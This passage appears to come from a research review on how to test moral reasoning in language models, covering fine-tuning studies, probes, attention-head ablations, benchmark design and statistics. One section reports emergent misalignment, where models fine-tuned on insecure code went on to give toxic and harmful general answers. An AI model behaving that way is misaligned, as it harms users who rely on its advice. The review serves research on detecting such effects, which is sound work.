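| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The first two copies did apply what they had learned to new dilemmas, but the figures may overstate the change. An and Du converted the raw rates of agreement with the three theories into scores using softmax, a formula that exaggerates or shrinks differences depending on a setting called temperature. If a model's raw rates are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, the first theory's score is 0.79 at a temperature of 0.1 but only 0.38 at a temperature of 1. The table also gives the best result from any point in training, as measured on the test dilemmas themselves. The deontological copy peaked halfway through training and then got worse.

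More importantly, a model can become more utilitarian without becoming better at moral reasoning. The utilitarian copy learned to favour certain options and to use certain words. An and Du didn't test whether it identified more of the relevant facts or weighed them more sensibly, and they report no scores on general benchmarks. Their experiment is good evidence that a developer can change a model's moral disposition with very little data.

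Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, are more pessimistic about how well such training generalises. They trained BERT, an old, small language model, to identify which moral value was at stake in a short description. BERT learned the training examples almost perfectly in some versions of the task, but it did clearly worse on new examples, and adding more training examples hardly helped. By contrast, when they trained it to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, more examples brought its accuracy on new reviews close to 100%.

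Liu and colleagues explain this by the gap between what sentences say and the moral issues they raise. "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" share little wording, but both are labeled authority and subversion in the data. A model that learns from similar wording won't easily connect them. They found that in larger models, too, success on a new case correlated with having learned from similar ones.

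This may be true, but the problem could also be the labels, which are much harder to assign than labels for film reviews. Many people would say that expelling a child from his own party is mainly unkind, and no amount of training can teach a model to predict an arbitrary label.

Liu and colleagues included a limited check on general ability in this study by measuring perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts ordinary text. Training Mistral 7B on the moral tasks raised its perplexity more than training it on film reviews did. So the model lost some of its skill with language through moral training, but perplexity doesn't measure ability in mathematics or science.

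Both experiments trained models on fairly simple outputs, through rewards or imitation. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* describes a way to reward whole arguments. A small judge model, trained to copy GPT-5's grades on the *MoReBench* rubrics, supplies the rewards during reinforcement learning, much like the verifier that Snoswell and colleagues proposed. A model trained this way would probably score higher on the rubrics, but the improvement might not come from weighing considerations better.

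### Bad conduct from insecure code

Narrow training can change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when insecure code was presented as educational.

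The educational version is the most informative control. Both sets of models learned to write flawed code, so if that skill in itself damaged moral knowledge, it should have done so in both. The training differed in the apparent purpose of the code. Plausibly, the harmful models had learned a disposition, meaning what kind of assistant to be, and could still have explained what was wrong with their own advice. Testers could check this by giving them the ETHICS benchmark before and after the training, or by asking them to assess the same advice as if someone else had written it.

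Testers also need general scores from before and after the training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that they have to distinguish misalignment from a loss of capability. A model that has become worse at medicine may recommend a dangerous dose without any change in its disposition. The paper introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that scores eight kinds of bad behaviour on 3,202 items and also measures capability, coherence and refusals.

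Even if capability held steady, this would show only that training can change conduct without changing general ability. It would show the same for moral reasoning only if the models' best analysis of moral cases also got worse.

### What probes can read

Other researchers look inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read one piece of information from this list. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

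score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b.

A positive score might mean that a sentence is about fairness, and a negative score that it isn't. Researchers choose the weights using labelled examples, then test the probe on new sentences. The weights define a direction in the space of possible hidden states.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six moral values, such as care, fairness and loyalty, on three small open models. The probes' directions for different values were distinct but overlapped a little. Pairs of them were about 75 degrees apart on average (a cosine of 0.26), while directions for unrelated non-moral concepts were almost exactly at right angles (0.013). This pattern appeared early in training, and related work by the same author found that even a model's first layer contained moral information.

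Each of these probes had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training examples. A probe like that can nearly always separate its training examples perfectly, even with random labels, so only its results on new sentences count. There were just eight new pairs for each value. Reblitz-Richardson also acknowledges that the overlap might reflect emotional content rather than morality itself.

Huang and colleagues used probes to predict which moral theories a model was drawing on at each step of its reasoning. The probes worked best at the 63rd of 81 layers in Llama 3.3 70B but at the 17th of 81 in Qwen2.5 72B, so there seems to be no standard layer for this information. The probes' error was 17 to 22% lower than that of a baseline that used only the step number, a modest improvement.

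*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports a "double dissociation" in three models, but between two aspects of moral text rather than between moral reasoning and general ability. One direction inside the models tracks whether a text argues from rules or from consequences, another tracks whether the judgement is positive or negative, and the two are almost unrelated.

Being able to read information from a model with a probe doesn't show that the model has a separate mechanism for moral reasoning. A probe could probably also tell recipes from football reports, but that wouldn't show that the model has a separate mechanism for recipes. The model may also not use the information, and the probe may be responding to particular words.

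*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) gives an example of the last problem. In Llama 3.2 1B, 91 features (patterns of internal activity) that seemed to separate moral from neutral prompts were mostly detecting the word "morally". The moral prompts ended in "is morally". When the researchers replaced "morally" with "typically", the features' average activity fell from 0.150 to 0.007. When they added "morally" to neutral prompts, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096.

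### Disabling parts of a model

Researchers have to alter a model's internal activity to find out which parts produce its moral verdicts. Liga and colleagues did this with attention heads, the components that carry information between words. They wrote pairs of phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". They then ran a model on the worse phrase, but replaced one head's output with its output from a run on the better phrase. If the model now judged the worse phrase more favorably, that head had helped to produce the verdict.

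They did this in 14 open models and picked the ten heads in each that seemed most specific to moral phrases. Then they tested the same heads on new pairs about other standards, such as greeting or avoiding the host of a party (etiquette) and inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip (prudence). Five people had confirmed that these pairs had little to do with morality.

The heads accounted for the same share of the effect on moral and non-moral pairs. The ratio of the two shares, moral to non-moral, was 1.00 (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07), or 0.90 when the prompts didn't include the word "morally". Disabling the heads removed a fifth to a quarter of the models' preference for the better phrase, and 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios from ETHICS. Disabling ten random heads removed only 1 to 3% of that difference.

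The models could still tell the standards apart. When asked which standard applied to a phrase, they favoured the right one 81 to 92% of the time. But in seven of the eight models tested, erasing or swapping this information weakened moral verdicts by only 2 to 11%. The models classed mocking a child as a moral matter and avoiding the host as a matter of manners, yet judged the two in much the same way.

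This is the best evidence so far against a specifically moral mechanism, at least for quick verdicts by models with up to 14 billion parameters. The comparison didn't include mathematics, so it doesn't show whether judging conduct in general is separate from mathematics.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did include it. They gave six larger models 46 short tasks in language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they estimated every neuron's importance by multiplying how much its activity changed between two versions of a problem by how sensitive the answer was to that change. They then disabled the most important 0.1% of neurons for one task and tested the model on the others.

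| Neurons disabled | Fall in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Average fall on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |

Disabling either the formal or the social neurons mostly left performance on other kinds of task intact. This is close to a double dissociation between social and formal reasoning. But only two of the nine social tasks involve judging norms, one about morality and one about social appropriateness. Most of the others are about feelings, beliefs or relationships, such as how Ali feels after winning a competition. The average score on the social tasks could therefore look the same even if moral judgement relied heavily on the formal neurons.

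The two studies suggest that judging people and their conduct may be partly separate from formal reasoning, but that moral judgement isn't separate from other judgements of conduct. That fits the suspicion that general benchmarks miss more than morality. This reading is tentative because the studies used different models and examined different components. Both also tested answers of about one word. A longer answer, such as advice for Ana about her Saturday, would probably use several of these groups of neurons at once.

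Nobody seems to have run a double dissociation with an adequate test of each ability. Han and colleagues come closest, but their two short tasks about norms can't represent moral reasoning. Among the training experiments, Huan and colleagues measured general ability well but didn't test moral reasoning, and An and Du measured only moral choices. The quickest improvement might be to give a good moral reasoning test to Huan and colleagues' three versions of Qwen3-14B, which are already trained and have general scores.

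## How to build and check a test of moral reasoning

That experiment would need a moral test that researchers could trust, and two groups published advice on building one in 2026. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, by Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in February. Snoswell and colleagues based their advice on the 69 evaluations they surveyed. Even a well-designed moral test might rank models in the same order as a mathematics test, so researchers who followed all this advice would still have to compare their test with general benchmarks.

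### Telling reasoning from imitation

Haas and colleagues start from what they call the facsimile problem. As *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains, nothing about how language models work guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in the text. OKdiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a Spanish news report on the roadmap, compares this to a student who gets a good mark by copying a neighbour's exam answers but may not know the subject.

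Models have probably seen tests written for people in training, so those tests are bad at detecting reliance on familiar patterns. Haas and colleagues therefore want adversarial tests, with unfamiliar cases that would mislead a model that relies on such patterns. In their example, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child, who would genetically be the son's half-brother. The case looks a little like incest, but nobody has sex with a relative. A sensible answer would instead discuss issues such as whether everyone agreed freely and what the family should tell the child. If a model condemns the plan as incest, its answer is probably based on the words for family members and doesn't account for how the case differs.

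A correct answer is weaker evidence, because a model that approves of nearly everything would also pass, and later models may have read about the case in the news. Testers can detect an overly permissive model with a reverse case, which looks innocent but isn't. For example, two people who grew up apart want to marry, and the story mentions in passing that their birth records list the same sperm donor. Testers can keep models from recognizing cases only by regularly adding new ones, which is expensive because experts have to write them and each becomes less useful once it is public.

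Changing one detail of a case at a time can provide more positive evidence of competence. Haas and colleagues use "moral multidimensionality" to mean that many considerations, some of them not moral, affect what someone should do. OKdiario points out that even choosing a dish in a restaurant can involve animal welfare, price, health and family custom. In UAB Reporter's example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A test can include several versions of this case, some with a relevant change (the lie hides an affair instead of a party) and some with an irrelevant one (Tuesday instead of Monday).

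Testers have to score relevant and irrelevant changes together, because a model that never changes its advice would get full marks on the irrelevant ones alone. Suppose a model changes its advice after 80% of the relevant changes and 30% of the irrelevant ones. Its score is 80 − 30 = 50. A model that never changes its advice scores 0, and so does one that changes it at random half the time.

Models can also decide differently depending on whether a detail is stated or left for them to infer. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, kept the dilemma and a person's demographic identity the same but varied whether the identity was stated or implied. For instance, a tester could write that a job applicant is Muslim, or mention that she volunteers at her mosque. Harmful decisions were 4.4 percentage points more common when the models had to infer the identity, and the increase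 persisted when they inferred it correctly. The models' safety ranking also changed. A test that always states identity would therefore make models look fairer than they are.

The last of the three problems is pluralism, meaning that moral norms vary between cultures and professions. UAB Reporter quotes Haas and colleagues as saying that we may need a "global initiative" to develop tests for particular cultures. According to OKdiario, the researchers suggest that a model could present the range of options a community would find reasonable, or switch to another moral framework when the user specifies one.

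Freire and colleagues describe the third problem differently, as models' tendency to answer from several incompatible perspectives without a stable standpoint of their own. A tester needs to distinguish this from useful flexibility. A model may be right to advise patients differently when a Catholic hospital and a secular one give it different instructions, but it is inconsistent if its advice switches between the two outlooks while the instructions stay the same. Repeating each case under fixed instructions would show which is happening.

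### Less curated cases

Snoswell and colleagues are more concerned with what testers ask models to do. Their survey shows how uniform the tests were up to mid-2025:

| Feature | Share of the 69 evaluations |
|---|---|
| Judged models on their verdicts | 99% |
| Used a fixed set of cases | 96% |
| Used artificial dilemmas | 54% |
| Used cases from real life | 20% |
| Asked for a justification | 48% |
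| Assessed the quality of the reasoning | 39% |
| Checked for consistency | 41% |
| Tested whether users could steer the model | 19% |

None of the 69 checked whether a model's justification was the real basis for its verdict. Only 10 checked whether verdicts fell within an acceptable range, although Snoswell and colleagues call that question untouched elsewhere in the same paper.

They recommend giving models the raw information that a working agent would have, such as long records of what it saw and did, without cutting those records down to the moment of decision. The test should also show whether the model notices when it needs more information. They would assess the model's justification in steps, comparing the model with human experts at each step.

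Their standard of reasonableness also covers a model's mistakes. When Ana asks whether to break her promise to help her brother move, a chatbot might underestimate how hard it is for him to find someone else that morning. That is a reasonable mistake, and Ana can correct it because she knows her brother. If the chatbot instead decided that promises to brothers don't count, its next mistake would be hard to predict.

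They also want tests of steerability, the ability to adopt a different moral outlook on request, within reasonable limits. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a working example, Philosophy Bench, which uses 100 everyday scenarios to measure whether models lean towards duties or outcomes. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its leaning the most when instructed to, but it also refused more requests after moral instructions of either kind. A tester should count refusals separately, because a model that refuses more often can appear to have become more dutiful. Steerability also resembles instruction following, a general skill, so a moral test that weights it heavily would probably correlate with general benchmarks.

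Both proposals reject the common practice of giving models tests designed for people. *LLM Ethics Benchmark* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) follows that practice, adapting the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the World Values Survey and some well-known dilemmas. Models give ratings from 0 to 5 with an explanation, and the researchers compare their answers with human data. This method costs little to run and allows easy comparison with people, but it reveals little about how a model handles an unfamiliar case. *Position* (2026), a paper on what moral evaluations miss, criticises using tests of values in place of tests of competence with norms. A model can rate fairness 5 out of 5 and still be unable to judge what is fair when two sisters inherit a house and only one of them lives in it.

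### Where the proposals pull apart

The main difference is between control and realism. Haas and colleagues need carefully constructed cases so that they can change one detail and attribute any change in the answer to it. Snoswell and colleagues want cases that nobody has simplified, in which it may be unclear which details a model used.

Snoswell and colleagues would grade a model's stated reasons, though they want evidence that those reasons are genuine. The one-detail tests don't require stated reasons, because testers can see from the pattern of answers what the model responds to. Snoswell and colleagues also propose training models on good examples of moral reasoning. Those examples would then be familiar to the models, so testers would need a separate, private set.

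Testers can combine control with realism by hiding the detail in a long record. In an earlier example, an agent drew up a staff rota from thousands of entries, and one employee took unpaid leave for his daughter's hospital appointments. A tester could make three versions of that record:

| Version | The employee's leave is for | Should the agent treat it differently from A? |
|---|---|---|
| A | his daughter's hospital appointments | – |
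| B | his daughter's football matches | Yes, it should usually give it less priority |
| C | his daughter's appointments at a different hospital | No |

An agent that protects the leave in A and C but sometimes overrides it in B has found the detail and understood why it matters, while an agent that treats all three alike may have missed it. The same record could include a non-moral detail, such as an expired forklift licence, as a matched control. This test takes more work than a short dilemma because the model has to read thousands of entries for each answer, and someone has to check that the rest of the record contains no unintended moral issues.

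### Does the score measure what it should?

After building a test, researchers can check its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is named for. According to Kearns, tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than they do with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). For example, two mathematics benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with a history quiz. If they don't, the scores are not evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

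A multitrait-multimethod table, introduced by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske in 1959, lets researchers check both requirements at once. It must include at least two abilities, each measured in at least two ways. The table below shows invented correlations between four tests given to the same models, with the tests' reliabilities in brackets.

| | Moral, rubric | Moral, multiple choice | Non-moral, rubric | Non-moral, multiple choice |
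|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral, rubric | (0.85) | | | |
| Moral, multiple choice | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
| Non-moral, rubric | 0.49 | 0.24 | (0.85) | |
| Non-moral, multiple choice | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.60 | (0.85) |

The two moral tests correlate at 0.60 despite their different formats, which is good evidence that they measure something in common. The two rubric tests correlate at 0.49 even though they cover different subjects. The moral rubric test and the non-moral multiple-choice test, which share neither subject nor format, correlate at only 0.24, so about half of the 0.49 correlation between the rubric tests comes from their shared format.

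If the two formats have unrelated effects, which are the same size for both abilities, we can estimate the correlation between the abilities themselves:

0.24 ÷ √(0.60 × 0.60) = 0.40.

Comparing only the moral rubric test with the non-moral multiple-choice test would give a correlation of 0.24, which makes the abilities look more separate than they are. Correcting for random noise would raise it only to 0.24 ÷ 0.85 = 0.28. A researcher who compared only the two rubric tests would report 0.49 and overstate how closely the abilities are related.

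The pattern can also show that the abilities are not distinct or that the tests are poor. The first column below repeats the example, and the other columns show alternatives.

| The moral rubric test's correlation with | Distinct abilities | One ability | Mostly format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Non-moral rubric | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Non-moral multiple choice | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.08 |

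In the middle column, another moral test predicts the moral rubric score no better than a non-moral multiple-choice test does, which gives no sign of a separate moral ability. In the last column, the rubric tests give similar results regardless of subject, so they probably measure how well a model writes answers that earn rubric points.

The published evidence resembles the last column. ETHICS, which has an answer key, correlated strongly with general benchmarks that mostly have answer keys too, while *MoReBench*, which uses rubrics, correlated weakly at best with answer-key benchmarks such as AIME. Format could explain the difference, but so could the models, since the two results come from different models with different ranges of ability. Ruling out format would require giving both kinds of moral test to the same models.

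A better comparison for *MoReBench* than AIME would be a rubric test in another field, such as OpenAI's HealthBench, in which a language model grades health advice against criteria written by doctors. An AIME problem has one correct number, so writing a thorough answer doesn't raise a model's score. On both rubric tests, a model gains from thoroughness and from whatever else LLM judges tend to score highly. If moral scores still had a low correlation with HealthBench scores, format would be an unlikely explanation.

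The comparison is imperfect because some health questions are also moral ones, such as what to tell a patient who refuses treatment. The researchers should remove those questions or score them separately. They should also use the same judge and length limit for both tests. Adding a third rubric test, perhaps on diagnosing engineering faults, would reduce the chance that the result depends on something specific to medicine.

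### Separating ability from size

Two abilities might correlate only because larger models are better at both. Kearns's structured capabilities model is a way to check for this, although, as an earlier section explained, his results are weaker evidence about size than he claims.

It combines two older methods. One is the latent factor model, which underlies the factor analyses described earlier:

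x = Lf + e.

In the equation x = Lf + e, x is the list of a model's scores, f is the list of its hidden abilities, L holds the loadings (how strongly each score depends on each ability), and e is error. With two moral tests and a mathematics test, researchers would hope to find an ability with large loadings for both moral tests and a smaller one for mathematics. The equation has no separate term for model size, so size can appear only as one of the hidden abilities.

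The other method, observational scaling laws, predicts abilities from the amount of computing used in training, but doesn't allow for measurement error in the scores. Kearns puts size at the start of the chain and error at the end. In simplified form,

ability = a + b × log(size) + remainder

score = loading × ability + error.

(In his version, the line linking ability to scores is curved.) The remainder is how much better or worse a model is than others of its size. Researchers can then check whether models that are unusually good at mathematics for their size are also unusually good at moral reasoning.

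Suppose moral and general ability correlate at 0.60, and each correlates at 0.70 with the logarithm of size. The correlation between the remainders is

(0.60 − 0.70 × 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70²) = 0.22.

Most of the original correlation would then be due to size. A developer could infer that improving a model's mathematics without making the model bigger may do little for its moral reasoning, although only an experiment could confirm this. The reason for the correlation matters less to a hospital choosing between models, because a general score would predict moral reasoning equally well either way. The method also requires each model's size or training compute, which companies often keep secret for closed models, so researchers would have to use estimates or leave out some of the strongest models.

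### A study with about 60 models

How many models would such a study need? Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 at the usual 5% significance level. On the scale used earlier for margins of error, 0.4 becomes ½ × ln(1.4 ÷ 0.6) = 0.424. The required number is

n = ((1.960 + 0.842) ÷ 0.424)² + 3 = 46.7,

or 47 models. The 1.960 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. With the 14 models in *MoReBench*, the chance of detecting such a correlation was about 29%. For a correlation of 0.2, the researchers would need 194 models.

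Failing to detect a correlation doesn't show that it is small. If 47 models gave a correlation of zero, the 95% interval would run from −0.29 to 0.29. That would be good evidence against a strong correlation, but a weak one could still exist.

The 47 models also have to be independent. Suppose the models come in families of three, and family membership accounts for 80% of the variation in both moral and general scores. The variance of the estimated correlation is then about 1 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.3 times as large, so the researchers need more than 100 models. Kearns describes an earlier study of general benchmarks in which Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models from a public leaderboard to 591, partly by removing redundant ones. He also warns that models are an odd population to sample, because companies may release only those that do well in internal tests and the population changes quickly.

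The sample should range from weak models to the best available, because a narrower range of ability would hide part of the relationship between moral reasoning and general benchmark scores. But the weakest models may fail because they can't follow the instructions, so the researchers should also report results for the stronger half alone, although those results will have a much wider margin of error.

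Noise increases the number of models again. Suppose the true correlation is 0.4, but a single run of the moral test has a reliability of only 0.6. The expected correlation is then 0.4 × √0.6 = 0.31, and the study needs 80 models. Averaging k runs gives a reliability of

k × 0.6 ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × 0.6),

which is 0.86 for four runs. The expected correlation rises to 0.37 and the number of models falls to 55. Four runs cost four times as much per model, but that may be easier than finding 25 more independent models. It would be sensible to paraphrase the scenarios between runs, so that the average doesn't depend on one wording.

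The researchers should use several LLM judges from different developers. If three judges each made mistakes on 20% of criteria, independently of each other, their majority vote would be wrong on about 10%. The actual improvement would be smaller, because judges tend to make some of the same mistakes. Philosophy Bench uses a majority vote between three models, but it also tests models from the companies that developed those judges. With a fourth judge, the researchers could leave out whichever one came from the same developer as the model being tested and still have three votes.

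Experts would still have to grade a sample by hand to find mistakes that all the judges share. A sample of 300 answers, with 23 criteria for each, would require 6,900 verdicts from each expert, or almost 60 hours of work at half a minute per verdict.

Dividing scores by length, as *MoReBench* does, mostly rewards brevity. A regression estimates from the data how much length matters:

moral score = a + b × general score + c × log₂(length).

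If c is 4, doubling the length of an answer adds four points on average. A model that scores 74 with 4,000-character answers is then equivalent to one that scores 70 with 2,000-character answers, and slightly worse than one that scores 72 with 2,000-character answers. Scores from human graders may need the same correction, because *A moral Turing test* found that length influenced whether people agreed with a justification. However, some answers are longer because they cover more of the relevant considerations, and the regression would remove part of that advantage. Asking every model for about 400 words avoids this problem, but then the test no longer shows how the models normally answer.

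### Predicting something that matters

A moral test could pass all these checks and still be useless in practice if it predicts nothing beyond what existing tests already predict. Measuring this added predictive value, called incremental validity, requires an outcome outside the test, such as how often a model acts well as an agent.

Libert and colleagues offer a way to measure this without settling moral disputes. When all parties in their scenarios agree, one option is clearly correct, and a program can check whether the agent chose it. If the same LLM judge instead scored both the moral test and the agent's conduct, its biases could create a correlation between the two scores.

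Suppose that, across the models, good conduct has a correlation of 0.30 with general scores and 0.45 with moral scores, while general and moral scores have a correlation of 0.40 with each other. The partial correlation, which the dispute over the Defining Issues Test also turned on, is

(0.45 − 0.30 × 0.40) ÷ √((1 − 0.30²) × (1 − 0.40²)) = 0.38.

General scores alone explain 9% of the variation in conduct, and the two scores together explain 22%. The moral test would add 13 percentage points, which a hospital might well think worth paying for. That gain corresponds to a partial correlation of 0.38, which takes about 54 models to detect with 80% power, so roughly 60 would be a sensible target for the whole study.

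If the partial correlation is near zero, the moral test might still be good. Snoswell and colleagues think that models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour. If they are right, even a perfect test of understanding might predict behaviour poorly. The study should therefore include a second outcome that depends less on disposition. For example, experts could rate the models' advice on new cases without knowing which model wrote it.

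The agent runs would be a large part of the work. Libert and colleagues used 10,500 runs per model on only three scenarios. The same number of runs would cover 420 scenarios, with five paraphrases of each scenario and five repetitions of each paraphrase, and would give a much better estimate of a model's general conduct. Testing 60 models this way would take 630,000 runs and require writing another 417 scenarios.

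The largest cost is probably the time of the experts who write the cases and check the grading. The grading itself can be cheap by comparison. If 60 models answered 200 moral scenarios four times each, with 23 criteria per scenario and three votes on each criterion, the judges would give about 3.3 million verdicts. At the prices Chiu and colleagues reported for checking their judges, this would cost less than $1,000 with GPT-oss-120b and about $72,000 with GPT-5. Adding a non-moral rubric test of the same size would double the grading cost.

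### What developers could publish

Model developers are well placed to do much of this because they can test unreleased versions and know their models' sizes. They also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what they found. To help the hospital, a system card would need to give a moral score with its margin of error, other models' scores on the same test, and results from a non-moral test in the same format.

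A description of a model's intended character can't replace a test of its moral reasoning. In its constitution for Claude, as The Decoder quotes it, Anthropic asks for standards of honesty "substantially higher" than those typical of people. Philosophy Bench gives some evidence that Claude has this disposition, since Claude diverged most from other models on honesty and preferred refusing a task to breaking a norm. But a model can refuse to lie without being good at working out what to do when honesty conflicts with something else.

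Any single moral score makes it possible to rank models, but it also hides who chose the criteria and what they disagreed about. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, uses the term "moral compression" for reducing varied moral views and disagreements to one principle, label or number. Developers could reduce the problem by publishing separate scores for noticing facts, weighing considerations and reaching a conclusion, along with the cases on which their experts disagreed. They could keep the remaining cases private and let outside researchers inspect them under confidentiality agreements.
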